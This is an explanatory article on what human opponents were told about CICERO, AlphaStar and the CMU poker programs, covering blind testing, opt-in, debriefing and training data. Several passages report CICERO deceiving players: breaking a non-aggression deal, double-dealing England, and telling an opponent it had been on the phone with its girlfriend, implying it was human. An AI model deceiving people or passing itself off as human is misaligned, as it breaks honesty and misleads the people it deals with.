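# What human opponents were told when AI systems played against them: CICERO, AlphaStar and the poker programs compared

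## What is there to disclose when an AI plays against people?

Researchers have long tested game-playing programs against people, but what those people knew about their opponent has varied a good deal between projects. In 2022 Meta, Facebook's parent company, entered CICERO, a program that negotiates in ordinary written language, in an online league for the board game Diplomacy. Meta told the other players only after the study that one of their opponents had been a machine. In 2019 DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, put AlphaStar on the public server of the video game StarCraft II to play people who had agreed to face it at some point, but did not tell them which match was against AlphaStar. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University tested the poker programs Libratus (2017) and Pluribus (2019) against recruited professionals who knew they were playing a machine.

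A project has several separate things to disclose to players and can disclose some while withholding others, so asking only whether the players knew is too coarse for these cases.

### The kinds of disclosure

The least a project can offer is *general notice*, a statement that AI systems may be present on a site or service, without saying in which games. CICERO's opponents had at least this. According to Meta's Diplomacy team (2022), in *Supplementary Materials for Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy*, webDiplomacy.net notifies its users that it takes part in AI research and that certain game modes let them play against AI agents. Users cannot tell from such a notice whether a particular game includes an AI, and they might even conclude that the other modes have none.

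*Opt-in*, a player's active agreement to be matched against an AI at some point, requires more of both sides. Blizzard Entertainment, the publisher of StarCraft II, announced the AlphaStar test in *DeepMind Research on Ladder* and gave players a button to opt in, a choice they could reverse at any time. The button informed players and also kept AlphaStar from being matched with anyone who had not opted in, as *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, 2019) confirms. Players who opted in knew that any ranked match might be against AlphaStar, but they could not estimate the odds because Blizzard declined to reveal when or how often it would play.

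*Game-level disclosure* means telling players that an AI is in their game. *Identification* means telling them which player it is. In a two-player game, the first implies the second, because the AI can only be the other player. In a larger game, an organiser could disclose the AI without identifying it, for example by telling seven Diplomacy players that one of them is a program and leaving them to guess which. The Pluribus experiment did identify the program. Brown and Sandholm (2019) write in *Supplementary Materials for Superhuman AI for multiplayer poker* that they gave each professional an alias and concealed the person behind it, but made "no effort to mask the identity of Pluribus".

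In a *blind match*, the human does not know whether the opponent is a person or an AI. In an *informed match*, the human knows beforehand that it is an AI. Players can opt in to a test and still play blind, as AlphaStar's opponents did.

Besides a machine's presence, developers can disclose how it works and what limits it plays under. This information matters a great deal in StarCraft, where a computer could in principle act faster and see more than any person. Blizzard told players in advance that AlphaStar viewed the game through a camera-like window and played under caps on its actions per minute and per second, which DeepMind had set in consultation with professionals. Vinyals and colleagues later reported the cap in the research paper as 22 non-duplicate actions in any five seconds.

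A project may also disclose what data it collects from players. Every match leaves a record that can be used to evaluate the program, illustrate a paper or train the next version. Blizzard told players in its notice that DeepMind would use the replays to assess AlphaStar and would publish replays with its results, but would not train on the ladder games. Data collection is more sensitive in Diplomacy because the record includes private conversations. WebDiplomacy removed identities and personal details from its archive before Meta received it, and during live games an interface did the same to messages before they reached CICERO.

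A program that learns during the contest raises a question of fairness as well as privacy, since players may want to know that their own habits are helping the other side. Pluribus did not adapt to the people it faced, but Libratus did in a sense. Carnegie Mellon University described a module that analysed opponents' bet sizes to detect potential holes in the program's own strategy, and Brown and Sandholm (2017), in *Libratus*, summarised it as augmenting that strategy "based on opponent behavior". The university's announcement before the match, Spice's *Upping the Ante*, said that computing would continue during the contest, but not that the professionals' bets would guide it.

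The remaining form of disclosure is *debriefing*, which means telling participants after a study what the researchers withheld during it. Meta's team informed all participants once the experiments had ended, asked for consent to publish their exchanges, and offered a way to reach the researchers. CICERO played 40 seven-player games against only 82 different people, so many of them met it more than once, and a debriefing after each game would have spoiled the next. But a player who would have objected learns what was withheld too late to withdraw.

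### Why testers blind a match

The usual reason for not telling opponents that a player is a program is that a controlled test changes one thing and keeps everything else the same. A rating or league table compares players fairly only if their opponents treat them roughly alike. If opponents know that one player is a program, some may set traps for it and others may go easy on it out of curiosity. Its score then reflects their behaviour as well as its skill, and nobody can separate the two afterwards.

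Blizzard gave players this explanation. DeepMind wanted matches where people used "their usual mix of strategies". DeepMind (2019) also stressed that AlphaStar had played on the same maps and under the same conditions as human players. AlphaStar was blinded too, since it did not receive its opponents' identities. Vinyals and colleagues describe the aim as "approximately stationary conditions", which means that the kind of opposition should not change as word of the program's habits spreads. Their final rating depends on this, because they computed it as if each result were an independent draw from the same conditions.

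The worry is more serious in Diplomacy, because a player cannot get far without allies. Meta's Diplomacy team expected people to look for the agent and then favour or shun it. In an earlier experiment without messages, players had said they tried to find the agent in order to attack it. The team also wanted to see whether CICERO could pass as human. This is the stronger reason for not telling players, because researchers may, at least in principle, find another remedy for biased opponents, but they cannot test whether a program passes for a person on people who already know what it is.

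Blinding also limits what a test can show. Vinyals and colleagues concede that their conditions do not directly measure how far opponents could exploit AlphaStar if they played it repeatedly. Depending on what one wants to know, strength can mean performance against people who suspect nothing in particular, as in a blind match, or against people free to prepare and probe, as in an informed one.

A controlled test also does not have to be blind. Everyone in the Libratus match knew which player was the machine, and the organisers controlled for luck instead. According to Spice, they arranged the four professionals in pairs and gave one member of each pair the same cards that the computer held against the other, so good cards helped both sides equally. One member of each pair played on the casino floor and the other in a separate room.

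Blind matches are only partly like single-blind drug trials, which testers may cite in their defence. Patients in these trials know they are taking part, have been told that they will get either the medicine or a placebo, and have agreed not to know which. AlphaStar's opponents come fairly close to this, although a patient knows that today's pill is part of the study, while a StarCraft player could not know whether today's match was. CICERO's opponents had only the site's general notice and had not agreed to join any particular experiment. The blinding also has a different purpose. In a drug trial, it keeps patients' expectations from affecting the result, whereas in a competitive game it keeps players from using the knowledge that their opponent is a program to help them win.

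### The three games

Diplomacy is a board game in which seven players each control a European power at the start of the twentieth century. The map has 75 regions, 34 of them supply centres, and a player who holds 18 supply centres wins outright. Armies and fleets move into neighbouring regions, and when two forces contest a region, the one with more support from other units normally prevails. If their support is equal, usually neither moves. Players therefore make little progress without help from rivals. Before each round of moves, they talk privately in pairs, and then all submit their orders simultaneously. Promises are not binding, and players "can misrepresent their plans and double-deal", as Meta put it in its own account of the rules. *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy by combining language models* (Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues, 2022) reports that players in the league CICERO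 entered could not see each other's usernames. They expected not to know who their opponents were, but they may still have assumed that those opponents were human.

StarCraft II is a war game played in real time. In its most common competitive form, two players each begin with a small base and a few workers, gather resources, construct buildings and armies, and scout for an enemy whose forces they can see only when their own units are near. A player who loses every building loses the game, typically after about ten minutes. The publisher's online service, Battle.net, ranks and pairs players by their Match Making Rating. In the model that Blizzard supplied to DeepMind, a player with rating *r* beats an opponent with rating *s* with a probability of about Φ((*r* − *s*)/568), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, so a player 568 points ahead should win about 84% of the time. Matches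 against AlphaStar counted towards this rating like any others, so its opponents had at least their ranking at stake.

No-limit Texas hold'em is the most popular form of poker. Each player receives two cards hidden from the others, and the dealer then lays out five shared cards in stages, with a round of betting before the first stage and after each one. At each turn a player may fold (give up the hand), call (match the current bet) or raise it, and "no-limit" means that a player may raise by any amount up to all their chips. The best five-card hand wins the money, unless everyone else has already folded. Players can therefore bluff, which means betting on weak cards in the hope that better ones will fold. Bluffing is sound strategy, because opponents would soon learn to fold to a player who bet only on the best possible hand. Libratus played the two-player version, known as heads-up, and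 Pluribus played the six-player version.

### Zero-sum games, mixed motives and equilibrium

In a *zero-sum game*, one side's gain is exactly the other side's loss, so neither side has anything to offer the other. Heads-up (two-player) poker is zero-sum, and so is a StarCraft match between two players, who compete for victory instead of money.

In a *mixed-motive game* the players compete and can also gain from cooperating. Two cafés on the same square want the same customers, but both do better if they share the cost of a street market that brings people in. Diplomacy is a mixed-motive game too, although its scoring can make this hard to see. In CICERO's league, each player's share of the score was proportional to the square of the number of supply centres they held. The shares always add up to 100%, so all seven players cannot gain at once, but any two can. Suppose six players hold five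 centres each and the seventh holds four. Each of the six has 25/166 of the score, or 15.1%. If two of them cooperate to take one centre each from another of the six, both rise to 36/172, or 20.9%, and the player they attacked drops to 5.2%. Being chosen as a partner can therefore raise a player's score considerably, and the choice may depend on whether players think the potential partner is a human or an AI.

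An *equilibrium strategy* belongs to a set of strategies, one for each player, in which no player can gain by changing only their own. *Superhuman AI for multiplayer poker* (Brown and Sandholm, 2019) uses the standard example of rock-paper-scissors, where the equilibrium is to pick each option at random a third of the time. Wins and losses then balance out on average, whatever the opponent does. In any two-player zero-sum game, an equilibrium strategy guarantees a player at least the average result they would get if both sides played equilibrium strategies. The player can also disclose the strategy without losing anything, because knowing that the next choice will be random doesn't help the opponent.

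That guarantee is theoretical and has limits. A program for a game as large as poker can only approximate an equilibrium. Brown and Sandholm point out that the methods used to train AlphaStar are not guaranteed to reach one. With three or more players, the guarantee no longer holds, even in a zero-sum game. Brown and Sandholm illustrate this with lemonade sellers who each choose a spot on a ring and want to be as far as possible from the others. Any even spacing is an equilibrium, but there are infinitely many, and sellers who each work out a different one will end up badly placed. Six-player poker has this difficulty in theory, but its rules forbid collusion, which excludes most of the cooperation that Diplomacy depends on.

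To *exploit* an opponent is to gain by playing specifically against a known weakness. If a friend chooses rock half the time and splits the rest evenly between paper and scissors, always playing paper wins half the rounds and loses a quarter. This is also risky, because a friend who notices can switch to scissors and win every round. Exploiting an opponent requires observing them, which means being able to recognise them from one game to the next. The professionals who played Pluribus could do this, because Brown and Sandholm kept every alias constant throughout the experiment so that players could track one another's tendencies. On the StarCraft ladder, AlphaStar's account was anonymous so that people could not track it in this way.

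## What were CICERO's opponents told, and what did they notice?

Meta did not tell CICERO's opponents that one of the seven players in each game was a program. They played on webDiplomacy.net, where bots were already familiar. People had been able to play against programs there since 2019, and Meta had run a tournament there under its own name in the winter before the league. Those earlier games did not let players talk to each other, which they did constantly in the games CICERO entered.

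### Bots on the site before CICERO

webDiplomacy's bots arrived in September 2019. In the forum thread *AI bots on webDiplomacy*, zultar presented them as able to stand in for people in "gunboat" games (Diplomacy without messages). Players knew that they were facing programs and discussed the programs' habits openly. One wrote in the thread that they might now play fewer live games with real people. Another had lost badly to a "relentless" Russia and then, as England, had beaten France and Germany at the same time because the two never cooperated. A player who knows that the neighbouring powers are programs can exploit such a weakness again.

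Meta began its own tournament, the Meta Speedboat Tournament, in December 2021. The organisers explained on its webDiplomacy page that players would be anonymous, would have five minutes for each phase and could not exchange messages in the game or anywhere else. Appen, a company that supplies paid workers to AI developers, provided the moderators. Players earned an hourly rate plus $10 for each game they completed. The instructions did not mention a bot, but its presence was hardly a secret. In March 2022, Hood commented on the play of "Meta's bot player" in *Zijlstra in Ridiculous Dip Game*, an item on the North American Diplomacy Federation's website, and explained that the gunboat tournament was meant to improve Meta's AI.

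By August 2022, an attentive regular could know that Meta had a Diplomacy program, that it had played on this site and that the site took part in AI research. All of this suggested a program that played gunboat, the form of the game without messages. The bots people had met there did not talk, so an opponent who chatted about plans and alliances would, if anything, have seemed more likely to be human.

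### Forty games

The league ran from 19 August to 13 October 2022. According to Bakhtin and colleagues, players had five minutes to negotiate each turn, which kept a game under two hours. They also report that CICERO played for 72 hours. It sent 5,277 messages, or about 22 to each opponent per game. The 82 opponents filled 240 seats, so each met CICERO about three times on average. Usernames were hidden, so players could hardly recognise an opponent from an earlier game. Bakhtin and colleagues mention CICERO's "accounts", so it apparently played under more than one name.

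Brown, Dinan and colleagues (2022), in the supplement to *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy*, call the decision not to tell players about CICERO an "omission". They say they withheld this information to see whether it could pass as human and to keep the evaluation fair, because people generally treat artificial conversation partners differently from human ones. They add that in the earlier experiment without messages, players who hunted for the agent often could not tell which one it was. Those players must have known, or at least guessed, that an agent was present, so Meta already had some experience of testing with people on the lookout. An agent that only moves pieces can hide quite well in such a test, but Meta could not count on this for one that also had to hold six conversations.

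CICERO's average score over the 40 games was 25.8%, which Bakhtin and colleagues describe as more than double its opponents' average of 12.4%. The second figure follows from the first, because the scores in each game add up to 100% and the six opponents split the remaining 74.2%. CICERO scored about 1.8 times an equal share, which would be 14.3%. It ranked in the top 10% of participants who played more than one game, and second among the 19 who played five or more.

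CICERO also came first in an eight-game tournament with 21 participants, held within the league. This is weaker evidence than the 40-game average because participants could play up to six games and only their best three counted. The eight games had 56 seats, so participants played fewer than three games on average, too few to drop a bad result. Only six participants played five games or more.

The winner played in the tournament as Franz Broseph. In *How Smart Are the Robots Getting*, a New York Times article reprinted by the Khaleej Times, Metz explains the name as the Austrian emperor Franz Joseph "reborn as an online bro". Metz places the tournament at the end of August, within the dates of the league, and also says the bot came first. He counts 20 players, while Bakhtin and colleagues count 21. He may have counted only the humans.

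### Who ran the league?

Bakhtin and colleagues write of "an online league of human players", which sounds as if Meta joined an existing league. The team gave a fuller picture on 8 December 2022, when it answered questions on Reddit through a shared account, MetaAI_Official. In an exchange that also included Specialist-Regret241, a user called edwardzachary785 asked how Meta had found its players and ensured a mix of skill levels.

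Two team members replied. One, signing as AM (evidently Alexander Miller), wrote that Meta had "joined a league designed by members of the active online Diplomacy community". The other, AG (Andrew Goff), wrote that "Markus was instrumental in organising this", and credited him with getting people to play a lot of games and with a good balance of players.

Markus is Markus Zijlstra, who co-wrote the CICERO paper with Goff and others. The paper gives Meta AI as the affiliation for both men. Zijlstra is also a well-known player who makes Diplomacy videos under the name Captain Meme, as Hood had told the federation's readers that March. Both answers on Reddit can therefore be true, because the community member who did much of the organising was also on the research team, though someone who read only the first answer would not have guessed this.

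Zijlstra, known as Captain Meme, had also been promoting the fast format. In June 2022, *Diplostrats Features New WebDip Interface* (Hood, 2022) drew attention to a video in which he played "Speed Press", a live game with five-minute periods of written negotiation instead of the normal fifteen. The hobby magazine Diplomacy World (2022) carried his article on blitz Diplomacy in its fall issue, which had a deadline of 1 October, almost two weeks before the league ended. Players who later looked up Franz Broseph identified the tournament as the first BlitzCon, which Zijlstra ran.

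The person who recruited the players was working with the team whose program they were testing, so Meta had no independent organiser to vouch for the choice of players, the number of games each of them played and the format. Nothing in this suggests that anyone rigged a game, and CICERO still had to win its centres against people who were trying to stop it. Meta was also not alone in keeping CICERO from the players, because at least one person they knew as an organiser and fellow player knew about it too and could not tell them without ending the blind test.

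Only a very suspicious player would have inferred from Captain Meme's involvement that a program was writing the messages. Players could have known that he had played in Meta's gunboat tournament, a different competition, and made videos about it. But others had played in it too, and someone who made videos about the game would naturally follow Meta's bot.

Specialist-Regret241, who claimed to have played against CICERO, wrote that nobody in the matches was at the very top of the game, then added that they had forgotten "some of the players who were involved in the playtesting and design side". If this meant the playtesting of CICERO, some opponents may have known more than others. But it could equally mean the playtesting of the league's new format, and one ambiguous comment from a pseudonymous account is not enough to contradict the supplement.

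### What the opponents noticed

Bakhtin and colleagues report that no message during the games indicated that a player believed they were dealing with an AI. One player mentioned in a chat after a game that one of CICERO's accounts might be a bot, but the suspicion did not spread, and the other players in the league did not detect that CICERO was an AI.

CICERO's messages did contain clues that it was an AI. Before the games, Diplomacy experts rated unfiltered messages that its language model wrote for 126 situations, and judged 87% of them consistent with the position on the board. In the games, messages also passed through filters, which had caught 83% of nonsensical messages in another test. Bakhtin and colleagues acknowledge that opponents still received some messages that contradicted CICERO's own plans or misdescribed the game.

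Bakhtin and colleagues suspect that players overlooked these mistakes because they were short of time and because people make similar ones. This is plausible, since a player with six opponents and five minutes has fifty seconds for each, including time to think about moves. A clumsy sentence then looks like haste. Metz similarly writes that one experienced opponent might well have realised that CICERO was an AI if the rounds had been a little longer. The fast format that Zijlstra favoured was thus also one in which CICERO was hard to detect, and Bakhtin and colleagues recommend longer negotiation as a harder test.

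Even an opponent with reason to be annoyed could keep talking to CICERO as a fellow player. *AI Deception* (Park, Goldstein and colleagues, 2023), a survey of AI systems that mislead people, reprints an exchange in which CICERO, playing Austria, had attacked Russia after agreeing not to. The person playing Russia asked why, as anyone would ask an ally after a betrayal in Diplomacy. CICERO answered that it had expected Russia to do the same.

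Players who never mentioned bots may still have suspected one. Bakhtin and colleagues looked for suspicion in what players wrote, which would miss anyone who kept their doubts private. Players had good reasons to do so, since accusing a useful ally of being a machine could lose them the ally, and they would look foolish if they were wrong. The later study *More Victories, Less Cooperation* (2024) measured suspicion more directly by asking players to mark whom they took for an AI.

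CICERO's opponents were also trying to win the game, not to spot a machine. In the imitation game that Alan Turing proposed in 1950, which Metz describes, the questioner knows that one of two conversations is with a machine and tries to tell which. Bakhtin and colleagues write that CICERO "passed as a human player", which should be taken to mean that it gave 82 people in a fast game too little reason to wonder whether it was human. This is an easier test than Turing's, but passing it is a real achievement for a program that sent thousands of messages.

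### The message about a girlfriend

People were left to assume that CICERO was human, and in one reported message it implied this itself. Park and colleagues recount that, after its computers failed for ten minutes, a human player asked where it had been and it replied that it was on the phone with its girlfriend.

Park and colleagues cite a 2022 tweet by Emily Dinan, one of the CICERO paper's corresponding authors. Her caption was that "our infra went down for 10 minutes" and that CICERO, playing France, "explains its absence (lol)". One of the developers therefore made the message public herself, and she evidently found it funny. The word "girlfriend" is Park and colleagues' own substitution, presumably for an abbreviation. They name the game that two of their other examples came from but not the game for this one, and it is unclear whether it was one of the 40 in the league. If it was,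 CICERO could have missed two whole negotiation periods in ten minutes, and another player would almost certainly have asked about the absence.

The message seems at odds with Meta's description of CICERO as largely honest. Team members repeated that description on Reddit. One, posting as MetaAI_Official, wrote that CICERO might change its mind about a move but "does not intentionally lie in an effort to mislead opponents", and Goff added that it only ever "lied" by accident. Park and colleagues dispute this, citing the game logs. In one game CICERO, playing France, agreed with Germany to move into the North Sea against England, and then promised to defend England there.

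That dispute is about moves. Meta based CICERO's honesty on what it called *intents*, the moves that CICERO plans for itself and proposes for the player it is writing to. The language model writes each message to fit an intent, and a filter removes messages that fit it badly. A sentence about a phone call has no corresponding move, so this method doesn't control whether it is true. The language model can still write one, because it has learned from people's messages how a player explains a ten-minute absence. The team had rules against off-topic messages, toxic language and repetition, but none of the filters that Bakhtin and colleagues describe checks whether CICERO is claiming to have a human life.

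Staying silent is different from making a false claim. Players in the league assumed the others were people, and Meta did not correct them. The name Franz Broseph slightly reinforced that assumption, though people choose all kinds of names online and a joke is not a statement of fact. In the message about the girlfriend, CICERO answered a sincere question with something that could be true only of a person. CICERO was not denying that it was a machine, since the player had asked only where it had been, but a player who believed the answer had a new reason not to suspect it was one.

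Brown and colleagues give two reasons for the omission. One was to keep the evaluation fair, which only required CICERO to avoid revealing that it was an AI, and an apology for the delay would have done that. The other was to see whether CICERO could pass as human, which is harder to separate from claims like this one, because a person who disappears for ten minutes normally has an explanation. Park and colleagues call the message a bald-faced lie and suggest that it may have increased the other player's trust. They do not show that it affected the game, and one message can hardly account for CICERO's results.

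### The reveal and the request for consent

Meta debriefed players only when the research ended, and the league continued until 13 October, so someone who played only on the first day waited at least about eight weeks to learn about CICERO. Metz writes that one tournament player found out several weeks after the event. Meta AI (2022) publicly announced CICERO on 22 November.

Brown and colleagues took their debriefing procedure, which included asking players for consent to publish their exchanges, from earlier research on chatbots that try to persuade people. Park and colleagues cite the published log of one game in which CICERO played France. According to its title, the log shows the dialogue with England, Germany and Russia. The conversations with the other three players are missing, presumably because those players did not agree to publication. But consent to publish is narrower than consent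 to take part. Meta counted all 40 games in CICERO's results, and Brown and colleagues do not mention any offer to remove a player's games from the analysis.

### The messages that trained CICERO

Meta also used other people's conversations, training CICERO on old games from the same website to teach it how people negotiate. Meta received 125,261 games, of which 40,408 included dialogue. Those games contained 12,901,662 messages, or about 320 each. Meta started with a language model of 2.7 billion parameters trained on internet text, then trained it further to predict a player's next message from the position and the conversation so far.

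Some of the people who later faced CICERO may well have written messages in this archive. Brown and colleagues report checking the site's automatic removal of personal details against 100 games that people had redacted by hand. The automatic system caught everything those people had redacted. This mattered because others can sometimes extract pieces of training text from a finished language model. Meta also restricted the messages to the paper's authors, for this research only, and promised not to release them publicly.

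The archived games were de-identified but still linked by account, which Meta needed to calculate skill ratings. It sorted players into five groups by rating and, when CICERO played, set the model to write like someone in the top group. CICERO also learned to overuse "he" from the archive, where 75% of the pronouns the team counted were masculine and only 1% were feminine. Brown and colleagues warn that it might misgender other players as a result.

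webDiplomacy users could get fairly exact answers about the 2019 bots. In the thread *AI bots on webDiplomacy* (2019), one user asked whether the training data included games under a certain scoring system. jmo1121109 confirmed that it did and listed how many of the site's classic games used each system, about 58,000 in total. Another participant pointed out that the dataset also had games from elsewhere. Anyone who followed the discussion knew that researchers were using the site's games to train programs.

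But those bots learned from moves, which everyone in a game can see. The archive used for CICERO also had private conversations, and Brown and colleagues recognise that players may not want these revealed. The only notice to users they mention is a general one that webDiplomacy takes part in AI research. A user might have guessed, especially after 2019, that this could include messages, but the notice as Brown and colleagues report it did not mention them. They describe redaction and restricted access as protecting the people who wrote the messages, and do not mention asking those people for permission. CICERO's opponents, however, could decide whether Meta published their messages.

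### How players reacted

There is little public record of how the 82 opponents reacted to the news. The fullest reaction came from Claes de Graaff, a chemist in the Netherlands who had played Diplomacy for nearly ten years, online and in tournaments around the world. He finished fifth in the tournament that Franz Broseph won. "I was flabbergasted", he told Metz. He said his opponent had seemed genuine and could read his messages and make plans that helped both of them. He said it had also lied to him and betrayed him, as top players often do.

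De Graaff meant this at least partly as praise. His account is also the best evidence that CICERO's conversation convinced an experienced player, since he had no stake in the research. But it is one person's recollection, given after he learned CICERO was an AI, in an article about how lifelike chatbots had become.

Specialist-Regret241 was less impressed. They claimed to be "generally crap" at the game, but reported doing better than CICERO twice and losing to it once. They thought the strength of the field varied a good deal, and called the format "a very new very niche variant". They also found it hard to judge how good CICERO's opponents had been, because online Diplomacy is so fragmented. The comment is a useful outside view of the results, though readers can't verify from it who wrote it or which games they played.

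The other favourable reports come from Meta. Goff wrote on Reddit that personal feedback to him suggested the league had been "a really fun event" for the players. He may be right, but he was reporting their opinions second-hand, and they may have been reluctant to complain to a member of the team. Meta AI claimed in its public announcement that players had often favoured working with CICERO. That describes their behaviour while they thought it was a person, so it doesn't show what they thought after learning it was an AI.

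The hobby's publications add little about the reveal. The fall issue of Diplomacy World had its deadline before the league ended, and Hood's two items appeared months before the league began. The 2019 forum comments describe people enjoying or losing games against bots, but those people had chosen to play bots and knew which opponents were bots.

De Graaff's surprise and Specialist-Regret241's verdict on the field both concern how well CICERO played. In these remarks, neither player said whether they minded being left unaware. Others may have given Meta their views through the contact it offered, but Brown and colleagues report no replies in their account of the procedure.

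## What did opting in tell AlphaStar's opponents, and did the matches stay blind?

CICERO's opponents learned about it only afterwards, but StarCraft players knew about AlphaStar well before it reached the public ladder in July 2019. Two professionals had already knowingly played it, DeepMind had released the replays, and Blizzard asked players whether they wanted to take part. Players still did not know which matches were against AlphaStar, and some tried to find out.

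### The matches against TLO and MaNa

A StarCraft II player controls one of three races, Terran, Zerg or Protoss, each with different units and tactics. The first AlphaStar played only Protoss against Protoss, on a single map. DeepMind tested it against two professionals from the same team, Dario Wünsch (TLO) and Grzegorz Komincz (MaNa). TLO played five games on 12 December 2018 and MaNa played five on 19 December, according to *The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans* (Korzekwa, 2019). AlphaStar won all ten games, and DeepMind kept the results secret until a livestream on 24 January 2019.

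HotHardware's *Google DeepMind AlphaStar Starcraft II AI To Secretly Battle Human Players* later contrasted these matches with the ladder test because MaNa had known ahead of time that he would face an AI. TLO had even watched footage of AlphaStar playing beforehand and felt "extremely confident", according to COGconnected's *A Well-Trained AI Took on StarCraft II Pros*.

The footage helped TLO less than he expected. Each game was against a different version of the program with its own strategy, so what he learned from one version did not necessarily apply to the next. Korzekwa counts 11 versions across all the games TLO and MaNa played, including a later game that MaNa won. TLO was also playing Protoss, though he specialises in Zerg.

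MaNa, whom DeepMind considered one of the ten strongest Protoss players in the world, was a harder test. In DeepMind's January 2019 announcement, *AlphaStar*, he said he had realised how much his play relied on forcing mistakes and exploiting human reactions. He could infer from knowing his opponent was a machine that these methods might fail, but not what to do instead.

MaNa found a weakness when he played one more game during the livestream. He kept threatening AlphaStar's base with a warp prism, a flying transport, and AlphaStar kept marching its army home. A good human player would soon have left a few suitable defenders behind. AlphaStar did not, so MaNa gained time to build a stronger army and won.

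MaNa was not facing the same program that had beaten him in December, so his win may not show what an informed opponent can do. DeepMind had given the new version a camera that limited it to one part of the map at a time, and had trained it for only seven days. The December versions had trained for about twice as long and could take in everything visible on the map at once. Korzekwa considers three explanations for the loss: the camera, the shorter training, and flaws that AlphaStar had always had and MaNa now knew how to use. He thinks the first two mattered most, partly because the new version seemed less able to handle events on opposite sides of the map. One game can't settle which explanation is right, but MaNa probably wouldn't have repeated the trick so many times against an opponent he expected to adapt.

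### The dispute over speed

TLO and MaNa knew they were playing a machine, but viewers of the livestream argued about whether it had played within human limits. DeepMind reported that AlphaStar averaged 277 actions per minute, compared with 390 for MaNa and 678 for TLO, and took an average of 350 milliseconds to act on what it observed. DeepMind concluded that AlphaStar had won through better decisions rather than faster clicking, quicker reactions or its wider view of the map.

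Five days after the livestream, DeepMind added a clarification to its chart of these figures. TLO's number was high because he used rapid-fire keys and certain key bindings, and AlphaStar's bursts of *effective* actions were sometimes faster than either player's. The averages did not show the speed of these bursts, which was the point in dispute.

Korzekwa compared AlphaStar's and MaNa's fastest five seconds in their second game. MaNa's peak was higher, at 615 APM to AlphaStar's 495, but it came early in the game and achieved very little, because he was flicking back and forth between his workers and his main building. AlphaStar reached its peak in battle, where it moved units individually, picked out vulnerable targets and lifted enemy units off the ground, all with perfect accuracy.

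Korzekwa then compared these games with 15 replays of matches between professionals. The humans usually peaked at 200 to 350 APM in combat, and after excluding commands unrelated to the fighting, he could not confidently say that any of them exceeded 450. Even in its slowest win against MaNa, AlphaStar spent five seconds at just under 500. Korzekwa had to judge by eye which commands belonged to a battle, and he warns that the comparison is harder than many of DeepMind's critics assumed. Still, he reasonably concludes that AlphaStar had enough of a speed advantage to influence the match substantially.

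For the ladder, DeepMind tightened the limits and made the camera restriction permanent. Blizzard told players that the new caps were stricter than in the January demonstration, but did not give the numbers. DeepMind published them in October in *AlphaStar* (2019), its second announcement under that short title. AlphaStar was limited to 22 actions in five seconds, or 264 a minute. By professional standards this was less slow than it sounds, because one action could combine selecting a unit, giving it an order and choosing a target, which the game's own counter could record as three actions. By that counter the limit was close to 800 a minute, although AlphaStar also had to use actions to move its camera, which the counter ignores for people. Vice's *DeepMind's 'Starcraft II' AI Is Now Better Than 99.98% of Human Players* also mentions an enforced delay of 110 milliseconds.

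TLO said in the October announcement that AlphaStar did not feel superhuman and that playing it felt "very fair". Vice quoted him as a professional who approved of the limits. He was well placed to judge, but he had helped DeepMind set them, and DeepMind lists him as a member of the AlphaStar team. His opinion is better evidence of what the designers intended than of what an independent opponent thought of the limits.

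### What Blizzard disclosed, and what it withheld

In July 2019 players could opt in through a pop-up window in the game, and they could change their minds later. Blizzard limited the test to Europe and to one-against-one play. AlphaStar could now play as any of the three races against any other, on the latest version of the game, and would meet opponents through normal matchmaking. Players also learned that they would face several experimental versions of AlphaStar.

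Blizzard told players that the matches would count towards their ratings, so they could lose points to AlphaStar without knowing it. Players who objected could refuse, which made opting in a more meaningful choice. Blizzard also warned that the plans might change as the research went on.

Blizzard openly withheld which accounts AlphaStar used and when it played, so players who opted in knew roughly what they weren't being told. David Silver, who co-led the project, repeated Blizzard's reason for the secrecy in Scientific American's *AI Beats Top Human Players at Strategy Game StarCraft II*, saying that the team wanted to know how well "this pool of humans" performed against AlphaStar under blind conditions.

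Blizzard promised a peer-reviewed paper and the replays of AlphaStar's matches, but it did not promise to tell people afterwards whether they had played AlphaStar. An opponent who wanted to be sure would have had to find their own game among those replays, and DeepMind had said it would remove usernames. CICERO's opponents were better off on this one point, because Meta eventually told all of them.

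DeepMind explained its use of data more fully in a separate privacy notice, which a player quoted in the forum thread *You can now play StarCraft 2 against DeepMind*. The replays would include each player's skill level and rating, the race they played, the map, and the date and length of the game. DeepMind would remove usernames, user IDs and chat, but conceded that some players might still be identifiable and that its staff might see a player's full details during a live game.

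The player who quoted this had been about to click "opt in" when he opened the privacy notice instead. He then said he would opt out "out of spite". Others in the thread told him he had misread it, because anyone who plays online shows the same details to every opponent. One of them thought DeepMind would use the games to teach its AI, which Blizzard had explicitly ruled out. That mistake is understandable, because the privacy notice referred to using replays in the "development of" artificial intelligence, which could be taken to include training.

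Players who relied on the gaming press could get less accurate information than Blizzard had given them. TheGamer wrongly reported that the ladder tests would train AlphaStar. Gong wrote in *Where's AlphaStar?* that DeepMind had removed all restrictions, when it had tightened those on speed and view. Vice wrote that players could opt out, which implied that they were included by default, when they had to opt in.

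### The games on the ladder

Vinyals and colleagues report that a majority of players opted in, but do not say how many. The pop-up probably helped, since players did not have to look for the option in a menu.

DeepMind tested AlphaStar at three stages of training. At the first, it had only learned to imitate human games. The second was partway through the later training, in which versions of AlphaStar played one another, and the third was the finished program. Each stage had a separate agent for each race.

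| Version | Training against other versions | Games per race | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaStar Supervised | none | 30 | average rating 3,699, above 84% of players |
| AlphaStar Mid | 27 days | 60 | within the top 0.5% |
| AlphaStar Final | 44 days | 30 | Protoss 6,275, Terran 6,048, Zerg 5,835; above 99.8% of players |

The test came to about 360 games in all, on a server with 90,000 players, according to Scientific American, so an ordinary player who opted in was unlikely ever to meet AlphaStar. The chance was much greater near the top of the rankings, where few people play at a similar level, and the final version often played professionals. It won 61 of its 90 games, 25 of 30 as Protoss and 18 of 30 with each of the other two races. Its rating with each race put it in Grandmaster, the highest league.

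### How players found the accounts

For the first two stages, DeepMind gave each agent a new account and let Battle.net rate it as it would a person. Each stage used three accounts, one for each race, and players identified the middle version from its accounts. According to Scientific American, they noticed that three accounts had played exactly the same number of games over a similar period, then watched replays of those games and saw actions that a human would find extremely difficult, if not impossible.

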